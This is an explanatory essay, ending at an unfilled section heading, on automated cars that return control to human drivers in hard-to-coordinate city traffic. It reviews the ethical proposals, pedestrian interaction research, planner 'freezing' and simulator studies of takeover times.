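# Automated driving that returns control to a human in complex city traffic

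## What the proposal says and where it comes from

An automated driving system uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate a car without continuous input from a person. Motorways suit these systems fairly well because they have few kinds of road users, who move predictably. City streets are harder because drivers, cyclists and pedestrians share the space and constantly adjust to one another. Some researchers therefore propose a cooperative design for cities, in which the automation drives in routine conditions and a human takes control or helps make driving decisions in harder ones.

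A woman is riding home in the driver's seat of such a car. For two kilometres it follows a wide avenue, keeping its lane and stopping at the lights without her help. Then it turns into a narrow street where a stopped delivery van fills the lane. The only way past is on the wrong side of the road. Cars are coming the other way, two cyclists are edging through the gap, and no sign or signal shows who goes first. The car alerts her that she must drive. She takes the wheel and catches the eye of the oncoming driver, who waves her through. She steers around the van and switches the automation back on.

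### The driving task and the levels of automation

Traffic psychologists divide driving into three layers, a scheme they usually credit to John Michon's 1985 work. The strategic layer is the choice of destination and route, here the choice to take the narrow street. The tactical layer is the choice of manoeuvre, here whether to wait behind the van or pull out, and if pulling out, whether to go before or after the next oncoming car. The operational layer is the moment-to-moment steering, braking and accelerating that carries out the manoeuvre. A person can make decisions at one layer without doing so at the next, as when a taxi passenger makes a tactical decision by saying "go round him" but doesn't touch the wheel.

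SAE International, the engineering body whose scale most of the industry uses, rates automated cars from Level 0 to Level 5 by what they leave to the human. At Level 2 the driver supervises all the time, so the woman would have been watching the street and would probably have seen the van coming. At Level 3 she may look away but must take over on request. She might have been reading and learned of the van only from the takeover request, the car's signal that she must resume driving. A Level 4 car needs no human fallback within set conditions. If the narrow street falls within those conditions, the car has to deal with the van without her, even if it only waits or pulls over, and any help from her is optional. So the proposal most naturally describes a car at Level 2 or 3. It fits a Level 4 car only if someone aboard may step in but doesn't have to.

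Engineers call the "set conditions" the operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. A manufacturer could leave narrow streets out of the domain, so the car would have to return control, or stop, before the turn. But the van can also cause trouble well inside the domain, on a dry day, at walking pace, on a street the car has mapped to the centimetre. The difficulty then comes from other people. Under the proposal, a human would take over in coordination-difficult situations like this one, where safe progress depends on road users correctly anticipating one another and no rule or signal settles who goes first.

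### Three strategies for mixed traffic

The proposal came out of an argument about crashes. Until 2015, people discussed collisions with automated cars mostly as hypotheticals. That year there were just under twenty real ones, most of them minor, with human drivers running into the back of slow automated cars. In February 2016, a Google car drove into a bus, and Google had to accept responsibility for a collision for the first time. In May, a Tesla in "Autopilot" mode hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, killing the driver.

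A common answer at the time was to make automated cars drive more like people. A consultant to the Dutch transport ministry's automated-vehicle initiative wanted "naughty software" that would break rules in situations where many humans do. The engineers Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton argued that human drivers do not treat traffic rules as absolute and would not accept cars that did.

Nyholm and Smids (2020) thought this debate was too narrow. In *Automated Cars meet Human Drivers*, which first appeared online in 2018, the two philosophers attributed the crashes to incompatible driving styles. Automated cars optimise their driving and follow the rules strictly, while people drive just well enough to get where they are going and bend the rules, and each predicts the other badly. One remedy is to program the cars to imitate people. Nyholm and Smids added two others, which are to make people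 drive more like automated cars or to keep a human involved in some traffic situations. All three remedies have ethical drawbacks.

When one kind of driving imitates another, it also copies its faults. Their main example is speeding, which raises risks beyond the levels citizens have democratically agreed to. An engineer who programs a car to speed because the cars around it do builds the offence into the product. Their rule of thumb is to conform one kind of driving to the other only where the behaviour to be copied is morally and legally sound, which in many cases rules imitation out.

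The reverse course means fitting human-driven cars with speed limiters, collision warnings or alcohol interlocks, which keep a drunk driver from starting the engine. Nyholm and Smids expect complaints about freedom and dignity. They mention a Canadian truck driver who went to court over a compulsory speed limiter, and legal theorists such as Jeremy Waldron, who see applying the law to oneself as part of human dignity. They reply that nobody has a legal or moral freedom to speed, and that drivers with a limiter still have plenty of other rules to apply for themselves. They also suggest that once a much safer automated alternative exists, people who continue to drive themselves have a duty to accept extra precautions.

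Human involvement raises a question of fairness. A duty binds only someone who is able to fulfil it, a principle philosophers call "ought implies can". Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin had already argued that it would be unfair to require people to take over in a crash scenario, because nobody can expect them to react quickly enough. Nyholm and Smids agree about crashes but deny that every form of human involvement resembles one. They propose first spelling out exactly what the human would have to do, then asking whether most operators could do it. They do not apply this test to any actual design. I would call this the main gap in the original proposal if the article had set out to make a recommendation, but its stated aim was to start a discussion.

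### The 2023 restatement

In 2023 two philosophers and a traffic engineer, Giulio Mecacci, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Simeon Calvert, extended the three strategies from encounters between cars to encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, which made the first two look worse. They pointed out that legislators answer to voters for traffic rules, and that a designer who decides which rules a fleet will break takes over the legislators' job without their mandate. Pedestrians never chose to share the street with automated cars, so devices that nudge them into machine-friendly behaviour would reduce their freedom and privacy for other people's convenience.

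In a more specific version of the proposal for human involvement, developers would stop pursuing full automation, at least in cities, and settle for the best possible cooperation between driver and machine. The automation would drive under normal circumstances. When coordination is difficult, the car would, by design, return operational control to the driver, "to the extent they are able to do so".

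This is a stronger claim than the original. Nyholm and Smids had only warned against assuming that full automation is always the ideal, and they had left open what the human would contribute. The 2023 restatement gives up full automation in the city and assigns the human operational control, where a driver who has been looking elsewhere has the least time to get things right. Worries about slow reactions therefore apply more strongly to this version. It also depends heavily on its proviso about the driver's ability, because it leaves open what the car should do when the driver is not able.

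Mecacci and his colleagues claim that the main benefits are better accountability after accidents and, in some particularly complex scenarios, better safety. They cite no study for either. They add that human judgement would partly solve the problem of people deliberately obstructing automated cars, for instance by stepping into the road because they know the car will brake.

They are more open about the drawbacks. Returning control creates a new coordination problem between the driver and her car, and they count such transitions among the biggest challenges in partial automation today. Safety is therefore among the drawbacks as well as the benefits. Manufacturers could also write contracts that demand constant monitoring, which hardly anyone can sustain, and then blame drivers who fail. Finally, a driver who must stand ready to steer loses much of the rest or working time that automation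 was meant to give her.

They mention one more complaint, that the strategy would hinder innovation, and attribute it to big technology companies. They name no company and cite no source, so the remark is not evidence of what any developer has said.

They do not adopt the strategy either, preferring a fourth, "designing for meaningful human control". This requires that the whole traffic system respond to the right human reasons and that someone who understands the system can answer for it. Returning the wheel to the driver is an option for cases where nothing else meets these requirements better. So neither article advocates the proposal. For outside support, the 2023 article cites two popular books, one by a historian of engineering and one by a law professor.

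### Mindell and Pasquale on working with machines

The historian is David Mindell of MIT, who has built underwater robots and flies aeroplanes, and whose *Our Robots, Ourselves* came out in 2015. He argues from precedent, and MIT News' *Robots and us* gives several of his examples. Planners of the Apollo programme expected fully automated flights with astronauts as passengers, but astronauts handled the moon landings, with a sophisticated computer that gave them more control. Engineers expected deep-sea vehicles to work alone, but found that even a little communication with people made them more effective. Mindell told Guarino, in *The Case for the Steering Wheel (and Against Truly Driverless Cars)*, that the Predator drone began as a wholly unmanned aircraft and ended up needing more than 150 people to operate it.

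Mindell's example from aviation comes closest to the van. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century*, he says that engineers solved automatic take-off and landing twenty years earlier, but had barely begun to solve it for crowded, shared airspace. Similarly, he says that full autonomy in driving assumes engineers have completely understood the task and the environment before the trip begins, while people on the spot see things that are difficult to foresee. They also constantly make small corrections, which nobody counts because no accident follows.

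Instead of full autonomy, Mindell wants a "perfect five" on a ten-point scale of automation based on the work of his MIT colleague Tom Sheridan. He told Guarino that the user should be able to move up and down the scale at will, to an eight or nine in some circumstances and a two or three in others. The driver might send a text message on the way but should not be asleep. Mindell accepts full autonomy in controlled places such as campuses and military bases.

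This supports the proposal less than it first appears to. Mindell's user chooses when to take more control, whereas under the 2023 wording the car returns control when the situation gets hard, whether or not the driver is ready. His examples are mostly astronauts, pilots and other trained operators, but the driver in the narrow street has an ordinary licence. His book also contains evidence against the proposal. In a passage that the Iowa City Public Library reproduces in its catalogue, he asks how the pilots of Air France 447 could have grown so dependent on computers that they flew a perfectly good airliner into the sea. In *Our Robots, Ourselves*, a review of the book, Hathaway quotes Mindell's view that automation tends to make a human task more complex and often increases the workload. If that is right, the driving left to the human may be harder than the driving she used to do.

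One of his arguments was a question he put to IEEE Spectrum in 2015: "Who has demonstrated a fully autonomous car that is safer?" At the time, no company ran a driverless taxi service for the public. Companies have since launched such services, so answering the question today requires looking at their safety records.

The law professor is Frank Pasquale, writing in *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book. The first of his four laws holds that robotic systems and AI should complement professionals, not replace them. He argues for it on the grounds of meaningful work and the governance of communities, using doctors, nurses and teachers as examples. He uses self-driving cars to show how hard Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are to apply. The cars promise to prevent many thousands of deaths a year but may put hundreds of thousands of paid drivers out of work, and he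 asks whether the job losses would entitle a government to slow the cars' adoption. He leaves the question unanswered there. In an interview, *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation* (Pasquale and Vaheesan), he concedes that horse-and-buggy drivers should not have been allowed to stop the development of cars.

Pasquale's first law protects the vocations of professionals, and a commuter at the wheel is not acting as one, so it gives the proposal little more than general support. His fourth law is more directly relevant. It requires every robotic system to indicate its creator, controller and owner, so that some person or entity is always responsible for it. This is awkward for the proposal because it offers a way to ensure accountability without a driver.

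### Three forms the design can take

The 2023 wording, read strictly, covers only designs in which the driver does some of the steering and braking. The older, looser idea that a human helps an automated car with some of its tasks allows three kinds of design.

The car can return the whole driving task to the human, as it did in the narrow street. Engineers call this traded control, in which either the human or the automation steers and control passes between them. The driver has to work out what the cyclists and the oncoming cars are doing before she can steer safely between them.

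Under shared control, the human and the automation act on the steering or pedals at the same time. In the haptic version, each receives the other's input as force, so the driver might turn the wheel towards the gap beside the van and feel it push back because a cyclist is too close. She never has to take over the whole task at once, but she needs to have her hands on the wheel.

The car can instead keep steering and prompt her for a decision. A screen lets her choose between waiting behind the van and passing after the next oncoming car. Like the taxi passenger, she makes a tactical decision, and the automation carries it out.

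## What makes a city traffic situation hard to coordinate

In a coordination-difficult situation, an automated car is stuck because its next move depends on what other people are about to do, while they are waiting to see what the car does. This can happen even when the car has a clear view, a legal route and working machinery. An automated car can also be stopped by a blocked street, by fog that hides the road from its sensors (a perception problem), by a solid centre line that forbids the only way past a parked lorry (a rule problem), or by a failed steering motor.

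One way to check whether coordination is the difficulty is to imagine the street without other road users. If a car stuck behind a delivery van could then pull out and drive on, the difficulty is coordinating with the oncoming cars and cyclists. If it would still be stuck, the difficulty has another cause. Real streets often combine several kinds of difficulty. The van may also hide a child, and if the centre line is solid, crossing it is illegal even when an oncoming driver waves the car through.

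The distinction matters because a human helps differently in each case. In fog, she may see no better than the cameras. To cross a solid line, the car needs permission, which she can give without any skill in reading other drivers. The case for returning control in city traffic assumes that people are good at anticipating what other people will do, so it applies only to coordination.

### Four test cases

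One half of the definition, that no rule or signal settles who goes first, turns out to be harder to apply than it looks.

Priority rules don't tell a driver whether a pedestrian intends to cross. At a zebra crossing without lights, the law in many countries gives the pedestrian priority, but a man standing at the kerb may be about to cross or may be waiting for a friend. Markings do reduce the need to negotiate. *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, by Lee and Domeyer, summarises 15 recent papers on how road users deal with one another. In one of them, Pipkorn and colleagues analysed American driving data and found that moving drivers and pedestrians signalled to each other least often at zebra crossings and stop signs.

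In a merge, the joining car usually has to give way. If it obeys this rule in dense traffic, it can be stuck at the end of the slip road until rush hour ends. It can merge only when another driver gives up their right of way. The same can happen on the narrow street, because many countries require the driver whose side is blocked to wait. The street fits the definition best when cars are parked along both sides and neither driver has priority.

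So a rule can exist and still fail to settle anything. Zhang and Theisen, also in Lee and Domeyer's collection, give another example with German data from junctions where traffic from the right has priority. Cyclists were more likely than drivers to disregard the rule, and road users of all kinds were more likely to give up their priority when they were turning right or had arrived later. The definition works only if "settles" means that the people involved reliably follow the rule and that following it gets everyone through. This widens the category and makes it depend on local habits, which a designer can't learn from a map or a highway code.

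A police officer waving traffic through does not make a situation hard to coordinate, because the officer's signals decide who goes first and drivers generally obey them. The car's difficulty is with perception and rules, since it has to recognise the officer, interpret the arm movements and give them precedence over the traffic lights. A human could help with very little effort, but a car that called on her only for coordination problems would not do so here. A designer would have to add officers, and probably road workers with stop signs, as a separate reason for calling on her.

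### How road users predict one another

People on the road predict one another mainly from movement. A pedestrian who sees a car slow down early expects it to stop. Small sideways movements carry information too. Lee and Domeyer describe an experiment in which Yang and colleagues put a driver and a pedestrian into linked simulators. Drivers drifted towards the pedestrian when they were going to yield and away when they weren't. Felbel and colleagues asked German motorway drivers to talk through lane changes. Of the cues the drivers mentioned, 45 per cent concerned context such as the spacing of vehicles, 42 per cent concerned movement, and only 13 per cent were explicit signals such as indicators.

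Drivers learn these cues over years of sharing the road with other people, and an automated car can behave in ways they don't expect without doing anything wrong. For example, it may stay behind a cyclist long after a person would have overtaken, and a driver behind who expects it to go may accelerate and hit it. Cars from different manufacturers may also drive differently, so other road users would have to learn what to expect from each kind and be able to tell them apart. The automated car's software, in turn, has to infer what people intend from their speed, acceleration and position. In 2015 the traffic psychologists Roald van Loon and Marieke Martens pointed out that researchers had not yet worked out which values of these measures indicate safe behaviour.

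Automation itself may cause little of the trouble. In a simulator study by Mohammad and colleagues, also in Lee and Domeyer's collection, the other car moved the same way in every case, and drivers overtook in the same way whether or not they were told it was automated. In a Dutch experiment by Berge and colleagues, a hidden driver made an ordinary car look driverless, and only 30 per cent of cyclists noticed the seemingly empty driver's seat before the experimenters asked about it. These results suggest that other people will read an automated car correctly if it moves as they expect. That is at least as good a reason to improve the driving software as to put a human at the wheel.

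### What eye contact and gestures add

The evidence is mixed on whether city traffic depends on exchanges like the glance and the wave that got the woman past the van. If it did, returning control to a human would have an obvious advantage, since software can't glance or wave.

For *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, Dey and Terken (2017) filmed busy places where drivers and pedestrians have to negotiate efficiently, and coded what each did. Explicit communication was rare to non-existent, eye contact played no major role, and how the vehicles moved mattered more. This suggests that a human who takes the wheel contributes mostly through how she moves the car, which automation could in principle learn to do.

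An experiment at Delft University of Technology suggests the opposite, though less strongly than its main figure implies. Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, showed 1,835 people online videos of an approaching car and asked them to hold down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. When the driver made eye contact, the share of key presses rose from 31 to 50 per cent, but whether the car braked or drove on had a larger effect. The car also approached at only 13 km/h, a speed the researchers chose partly because they expected eye contact to matter more when cars are slow, and they zoomed in to mimic the focused attention that people give to approaching cars. On a real street, glare, shadow or darkness often hides the driver.

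Gestures may be rare on average but more common in the cases that matter most for the proposal. In *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (2025), Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues examined video of drivers yielding to pedestrians and found more gestures in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones. Drivers gestured to sort out the right of way, while pedestrians mostly gestured to say thank you. Lee and Domeyer likewise report that encounters tend to begin with movement cues and that explicit cues become more frequent as people get closer together. Situations that are hard to coordinate are ambiguous and involve people moving slowly and close together, so gestures can still be useful in the few minutes for which the car would call a human.

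Engineers have tried to replace the missing driver with lights or displays on the outside of the car. In a virtual-reality experiment by Lau and colleagues, a display that showed when the car was yielding led people to start crossing earlier and to trust the car more. When the display showed that the car was yielding but the car drove on, three of the 31 participants crossed unsafely, whereas none did so without a display. International guidance now recommends that such displays never contradict the car's motion and never advise other people what to do, because the designer cannot foresee every context. Drivers give such advice when they wave someone across, so a display that follows the guidance cannot fully replace a driver.

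A person in the driver's seat can also mislead pedestrians. While the automation is driving, a pedestrian may make eye contact with her and take it as a promise to stop, although the automation decides whether the car stops. If eye contact makes people feel safer, as it did in the Delft videos, a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car may falsely reassure pedestrians for most of the journey.

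### The crossing game

The road users described so far try to cooperate, but a pedestrian may instead exploit the fact that an automated car will stop for her. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. It models the crossing as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The pedestrian and the car's occupants each want to go first, but a collision is far worse for the pedestrian.

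The logic is easy to follow with invented numbers. Suppose crossing at once, compared with waiting, is worth 1 to the pedestrian, and being hit costs her 10,000. If *p* is the chance that the car fails to stop, then

value of stepping out = 1 − 10,000 × *p*

and the value of waiting is 0. She gains by stepping out whenever *p* is below 1 in 10,000. If human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 1,000, stepping out is worth −9, and she waits. If an automated car fails 1 time in 1,000,000, stepping out is worth 0.99, and she walks.

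Most human drivers would stop for a pedestrian crossing the street, but she waits because a few are drunk or looking at a phone, and she can't tell which ones from the kerb. Millard-Ball writes in his own summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), that a pedestrian facing an automated car knows it will be neither drunk nor distracted, so she can cross "with impunity" as long as the car has room to brake. He therefore expects automated cars to be slow in dense city centres. Cities might respond by fencing off pavements or giving pedestrians more of the street.

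Now suppose that some cars are under human control and look the same as the rest. If the share with a human driving is *h*, the chance that the next car fails to stop is

*p* = *h*/1,000 + (1 − *h*)/1,000,000.

This reaches 1 in 10,000 when *h* is just under 10 per cent. On these numbers, a pedestrian would stay on the kerb if one car in ten had a human driver, even though the other nine would almost certainly stop.

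Returning control to a human is claimed to discourage people from deliberately obstructing automated cars. In the game, this could work because the pedestrian waits when the human might hit her. That makes it an uncomfortable argument, since the deterrent would disappear if the human drove as reliably as the automation. The handover may also come too late, because a pedestrian who has already stepped out in front of a stationary car gains or loses little by learning that its passenger is about to take the wheel.

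The game also assumes that pedestrians know what kind of car is coming and adjust to it. When UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* reported on the model, Millard-Ball had not tested it with a real automated car. In an experiment summarised by Lee and Domeyer, Harkin and colleagues used a hidden driver to make a turning car look automated. Pedestrians and cyclists started to cross sooner than they did in front of an ordinary car, as the game predicts. They also turned to look at the car more often, although they did not report feeling less safe. Only 18.7 per cent correctly identified it as automated. The experiment therefore gives the theory weak support. People may learn to exploit automated cars once they can easily recognise them, but the experiment doesn't show how many will.

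### The freezing robot

An automated car can also get stuck when nobody is trying to exploit it. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, has to predict where everyone will be over the next few seconds. When a dense crowd passes a certain level of complexity, a robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this in *Unfreezing the robot* and called it the freezing robot problem.

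This happens partly because a planner's uncertainty grows the further ahead it predicts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its estimate of a pedestrian's speed has a typical error of 0.3 metres per second. Her predicted position has a typical error of 0.3 metres after one second and 1.5 metres after five. A cautious planner that allows twice the typical error on either side must keep clear of a six-metre stretch of her path. With a few more pedestrians, the stretches overlap and leave no gap, even though the pedestrians would have walked through without touching.

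In his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argued that better predictions of each person's path would not be enough to get a robot through a crowd. If three friends were walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner that had predicted their paths exactly would still find no gap, because it would treat those paths as fixed. In reality, the friends would step aside if the robot kept coming. People get through crowds by making room for one another, and a planner that predicts each person separately doesn't account for this.

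Trautman's alternative predicts everyone's path together with the robot's. The planner starts with a range of likely paths for each person, then gives more weight to combinations in which the people and the robot adjust their paths to avoid one another. He tested it in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, over 488 runs with several planners. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version performed about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that did not account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

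In that dining hall, a human operator clearly outperformed a planner that ignored cooperation, but did roughly as well as one that included it. Much of what a human adds by taking control may therefore be a skill that current software lacks but later software can acquire. But a dining-hall robot moves slowly and can bump into someone without killing them, while a car that wrongly counts on a cyclist to make room may kill the cyclist.

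*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that predicts the zone where it would freeze or get in people's way, then steers around it. In challenging indoor scenarios, the method cut freezing by more than 80 per cent. It suits a robot in a wide lobby, but a car in a narrow street has no room to steer around such a zone.

Recent work on cars treats movement as a way of negotiating. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) starts from the premise that a car's planned behaviour changes what the pedestrian does next, so the planner has to estimate her reaction before choosing. She will probably cross if the car brakes early and wait if it holds its speed. The planner can compare these options by their likely outcomes, whereas an older planner would take her path as given and look for a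 gap in it.

An automated car's signals have to be large enough for people to notice. Mohammad and colleagues programmed a simulated automated car to hint at its intentions by slowing briefly, but this changed neither the gaps that other drivers accepted nor how quickly they responded. Lee and Domeyer suggest that the drivers may have been unable to perceive such slight changes in the simulator. A planner that negotiates well in theory can still fail if other road users don't understand what the car is signaling.

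### When should the car call the human?

A cooperative design needs a trigger, a rule for when the car should request help from the human. Any trigger can miss a hard situation or call the human when the automation would have managed.

The simplest rule is to return control at mapped places, such as the entrance to a street known for its deliveries. Road layout affects how much people have to negotiate, as the findings on zebra crossings indicate, so a map is of some use in predicting where a driver will be needed. It also allows plenty of notice, because the car's distance from the place is known minutes ahead. But a van can stop anywhere, and a map made last month won't include it. The rule also returns control at four in the morning, when the street is empty. If the designer adds more streets to cover more vans, there will be more false alarms, and in a dense city centre the driver may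 end up driving most of the way.

A forecast of difficulty could use live information such as the time of day, roadworks, reports from cars ahead, or a group of cyclists two hundred metres away. It would flag some of the vans but not the empty street. However, hard situations are much rarer than easy ones, so false alarms can outnumber useful warnings. In an invented example, a trip contains 200 encounters with other road users, two of them hard, and the forecast catches 90 per cent of the hard ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the easy ones. On average, the driver gets 1.8 useful calls and 9.9 useless ones. A stricter setting might wrongly flag only 1 per cent of the easy encounters, reducing the useless calls to about two. But if it also catches only 60 per cent of the hard encounters, the driver gets no warning of the other 40 per cent. Any forecast of rare events involves this trade-off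 between false alarms and missed events.

The car could instead call the human when its planner's predictions become uncertain. This needs no map and responds to the van that is actually there. However, Trautman's argument shows that uncertainty is an unreliable sign of difficulty. A crude planner's predictions spread out in any crowd, even one that would part easily, which produces false alarms. A car whose planner makes very precise predictions can be stuck behind the three friends without any uncertainty to trigger a call. The worst miss occurs when a prediction is confident but wrong, for instance that a cyclist will wait when he is about to pull out, because the car then doesn't call the human at all.

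A more direct signal is that the planner has found no acceptable path. This signal comes late, which matters more in some situations than in others. Behind the delivery van, the car can stop before it alerts the woman to take over. She can then look up, take in the street and start when she is ready, though the drivers behind her may get a little impatient. In a merge, the car is still moving toward the end of its lane when the planner fails to find a gap, so she has to find one in the distance that remains.

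## Handing the whole driving task back to the driver

Whatever triggers a takeover request, the driver responds in several steps. Suppose the woman on her way home is reading when the car, still moving at 50 km/h, alerts her to the van ahead. She looks up at the road, moves her hands to the wheel and her foot to the brake, and works out what is happening around the van. Then she brakes or steers for the first time. Some time later, she is driving as steadily as if she had been driving all along.

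These steps overlap, and some vary much more than others. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite two studies in which the time drivers needed to get their hands and feet ready hardly varied between situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. Understanding the scene takes longer when more is happening in it, so a driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not have noticed the cyclists.

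Takeover time is the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action, which experimenters usually define as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10 per cent of its travel. Stable driving comes later. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, cite earlier work in which drivers took about ten seconds to respond and another 25 to 30 to regain stable control.

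Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver resumes control. Researchers judge it by how hard the driver brakes or swerves, how much the steering varies, whether the car crashes, and how short the time to collision gets. Time to collision is the number of seconds until the car would hit an object if the car and the object kept their current speed and direction. These measures can conflict, since a driver who brakes violently keeps a comfortable time to collision but does not drive smoothly. Liang and colleagues count 38 indicators of takeover quality and find no accepted standard among them.

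A fast takeover can also be a bad one. Drivers act sooner when they have little notice, but they tend to overreact. So the time budget, the time between the request and the moment at which the car can no longer cope or reaches a hazard, has to cover more than the takeover time:

time budget > takeover time + time for the manoeuvre

If the woman takes 2.7 seconds to act and then needs 4 seconds (an invented figure) to check the road and change lanes, the car must alert her at least 6.7 seconds ahead, or 93 metres at 50 km/h. A driver who takes 6 seconds to act needs 10 seconds' notice, or 139 metres.

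### How much time drivers need

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles published between 2010 and 2025 to find out how much time drivers should be given to take over. An earlier meta-analysis that they draw on found an overall average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. Within a study, most drivers usually take close to the average time but a minority take far longer, so a time budget that suits the average driver is too short for many others.

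The review lists 23 factors that affect takeover time, including the driver's age, fatigue, trust in the automation and activity before the request, as well as the traffic. Of these, traffic is the most relevant to cities. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density. Age had no clear effect in that experiment, but in another, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 for younger ones.

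Researchers have recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues split the budget into takeover time and a buffer, and calculate from a set of example studies that the average buffer was 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. That would mean drivers need most of the budget for what they do after their first action. The exact figure is less certain, because in eight of the 11 studies they list, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried or an even longer one. Even if drivers do better with 7 seconds than with 4, an experiment that tests only those two budgets can't show that 7 is enough.

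Ten of the 11 studies in the same list report the car's speed, and the lowest is 60 km/h. None of those ten tested a handover at the speed of a car on a narrow street, a gap that matters more for city traffic.

Past a certain point, giving drivers more time to take over stops making takeovers safer, and drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore hypothesise that results improve and then slowly decline as the time budget grows, but they leave this for others to measure. They favour time budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation, which requires the car to predict how long that driver will need to take over.

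Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Drivers*, outline one way to do so. The car would store past takeovers, look up the most similar ones when a new request is due, and reuse the time budget that had worked best. If the takeover went badly, the software would correct the budget by the error in its prediction. For example, a driver who took 5 seconds when the software expected 3 would get 2 more seconds next time. The method has no experimental results yet. If the car found no similar case, it would give the driver 4 seconds. The paper describes this as conservative, but it is less than any budget recommended in the studies that Liang and colleagues list.

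### City and highway compared

If dense traffic makes drivers slower to take over, takeovers should go worse in the city. Three simulator experiments have compared takeovers inside and outside the city, and each had a different result.

In *Behavioral and Physiological Responses to Takeovers in Different Scenarios*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put 40 university students in a simulated Level 3 car and gave them a memory task on a tablet. Each student had to take over four times, on city roads at 35 mph (56 km/h) and on highways at 60 mph (97 km/h). Half of them had to change lanes to avoid an obstacle such as a stranded vehicle or a construction barrier. The other half had to keep the car in its lane on a curve. The car always issued the takeover request 100 metres before the obstacle or curve and stopped driving itself at the same moment.

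| | City, lane change | Highway, lane change | City, curve | Highway, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time (s) | 2.05 | 1.78 | 2.87 | 3.24 |
| Strongest acceleration, any direction (m/s²) | 3.44 | 6.56 | 3.79 | 2.70 |
| Shortest time to collision (s) | 1.63 | 0.41 | – | – |

When drivers had to change lanes, they were clearly safer in the city than on the highway. They reacted about equally fast in both places but manoeuvred much more gently in the city, and four of the five crashes happened on the highway. On curves, city drivers acted sooner and kept their lane position better, but they steered and braked less smoothly.

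The fixed distance of 100 metres explains most of the lane-change result. It gave drivers 6.39 seconds in the city but only 3.73 on the highway. After the average takeover time, city drivers had about 4.3 seconds left for the manoeuvre and highway drivers about 2. The comparison is fair for a car whose sensors have the same range everywhere, but it mainly measures the advantage of driving slowly.

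The study by Du and colleagues also leaves out most of what makes city traffic hard to coordinate. They kept the traffic density the same in both settings, and none of their eight events centred on predicting what another road user would do. The closest was a junction with broken traffic lights, which they used only for practice.

*Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from 18 drivers at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Each driver took over six times, once in the city and once on the highway after each of three activities: listening to music, watching a video, and reading news and summarising it aloud. Drivers reacted more slowly in the city, found it more demanding and looked around more widely. Video and news generally slowed them more than music did. In interviews, they said city roads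 were more complex despite the lower speed, but a mistake on the highway could have worse consequences.

The difference between city and highway had an effect size of 0.683, conventionally medium to large, meaning that the average difference was about two-thirds as large as its typical variation from driver to driver. But only 12 drivers remained in this comparison after Liu and colleagues excluded invalid data. With so few, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.05 to 1.3, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large. They also timed the reactions by hand from video. Their result suggests that drivers react later in the city, but they did not measure how well anyone drove afterwards.

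The third experiment suggests why the answers differ. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) gave 29 participants seven seconds' notice of hazards such as crashes and roadworks, in a city with an average limit of 30 km/h and on faster rural roads. Participants took over in an average of 2.43 seconds in the city and 2.92 seconds on rural roads, but they missed 11 requests in the city and seven on rural roads. When the researchers counted every missed request as a seven-second takeover, the difference in takeover time was no longer statistically significant.

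Gomaa and colleagues classed this slow city as the easier environment. In a second study, they fixed the speed at 70 km/h everywhere, filled the city with traffic, and classed it as the harder environment. City driving combines low speed, which gives the driver more time, with clutter and other people, which give her more to understand. An experiment's result depends on which of these its designers included. The street with the van combines very low speed with a lot of negotiation, and none of the three experiments tested that combination.

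### What a small simulator study can't show

Small samples are reasonable for measuring averages such as takeover time, because every driver contributes a measurement, but they are poor for measuring crash rates. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, about 40 takeovers involved changing lanes in the city, and one ended in a crash. Even if each takeover counts as independent, that result is compatible with a true crash rate from less than 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 8. A carmaker would need to know whether the rate was nearer 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and no experiment with 40 people can distinguish those.

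The participants are also better prepared to take over than ordinary drivers. In the Michigan experiment their average age was 22.8, and an experimenter had corrected their mistakes during practice. They knew they would have to take over, and they did so several times within an hour, whereas a commuter might go for weeks without a request and lose vigilance or skill. But participants may take less care than they would on a real street, because a simulator can't injure anyone.

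Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. They warn against applying simulator results directly to real driving. The shorter time doesn't show that real takeovers are safer, because it doesn't measure what the drivers did next.

### Can a better request help?

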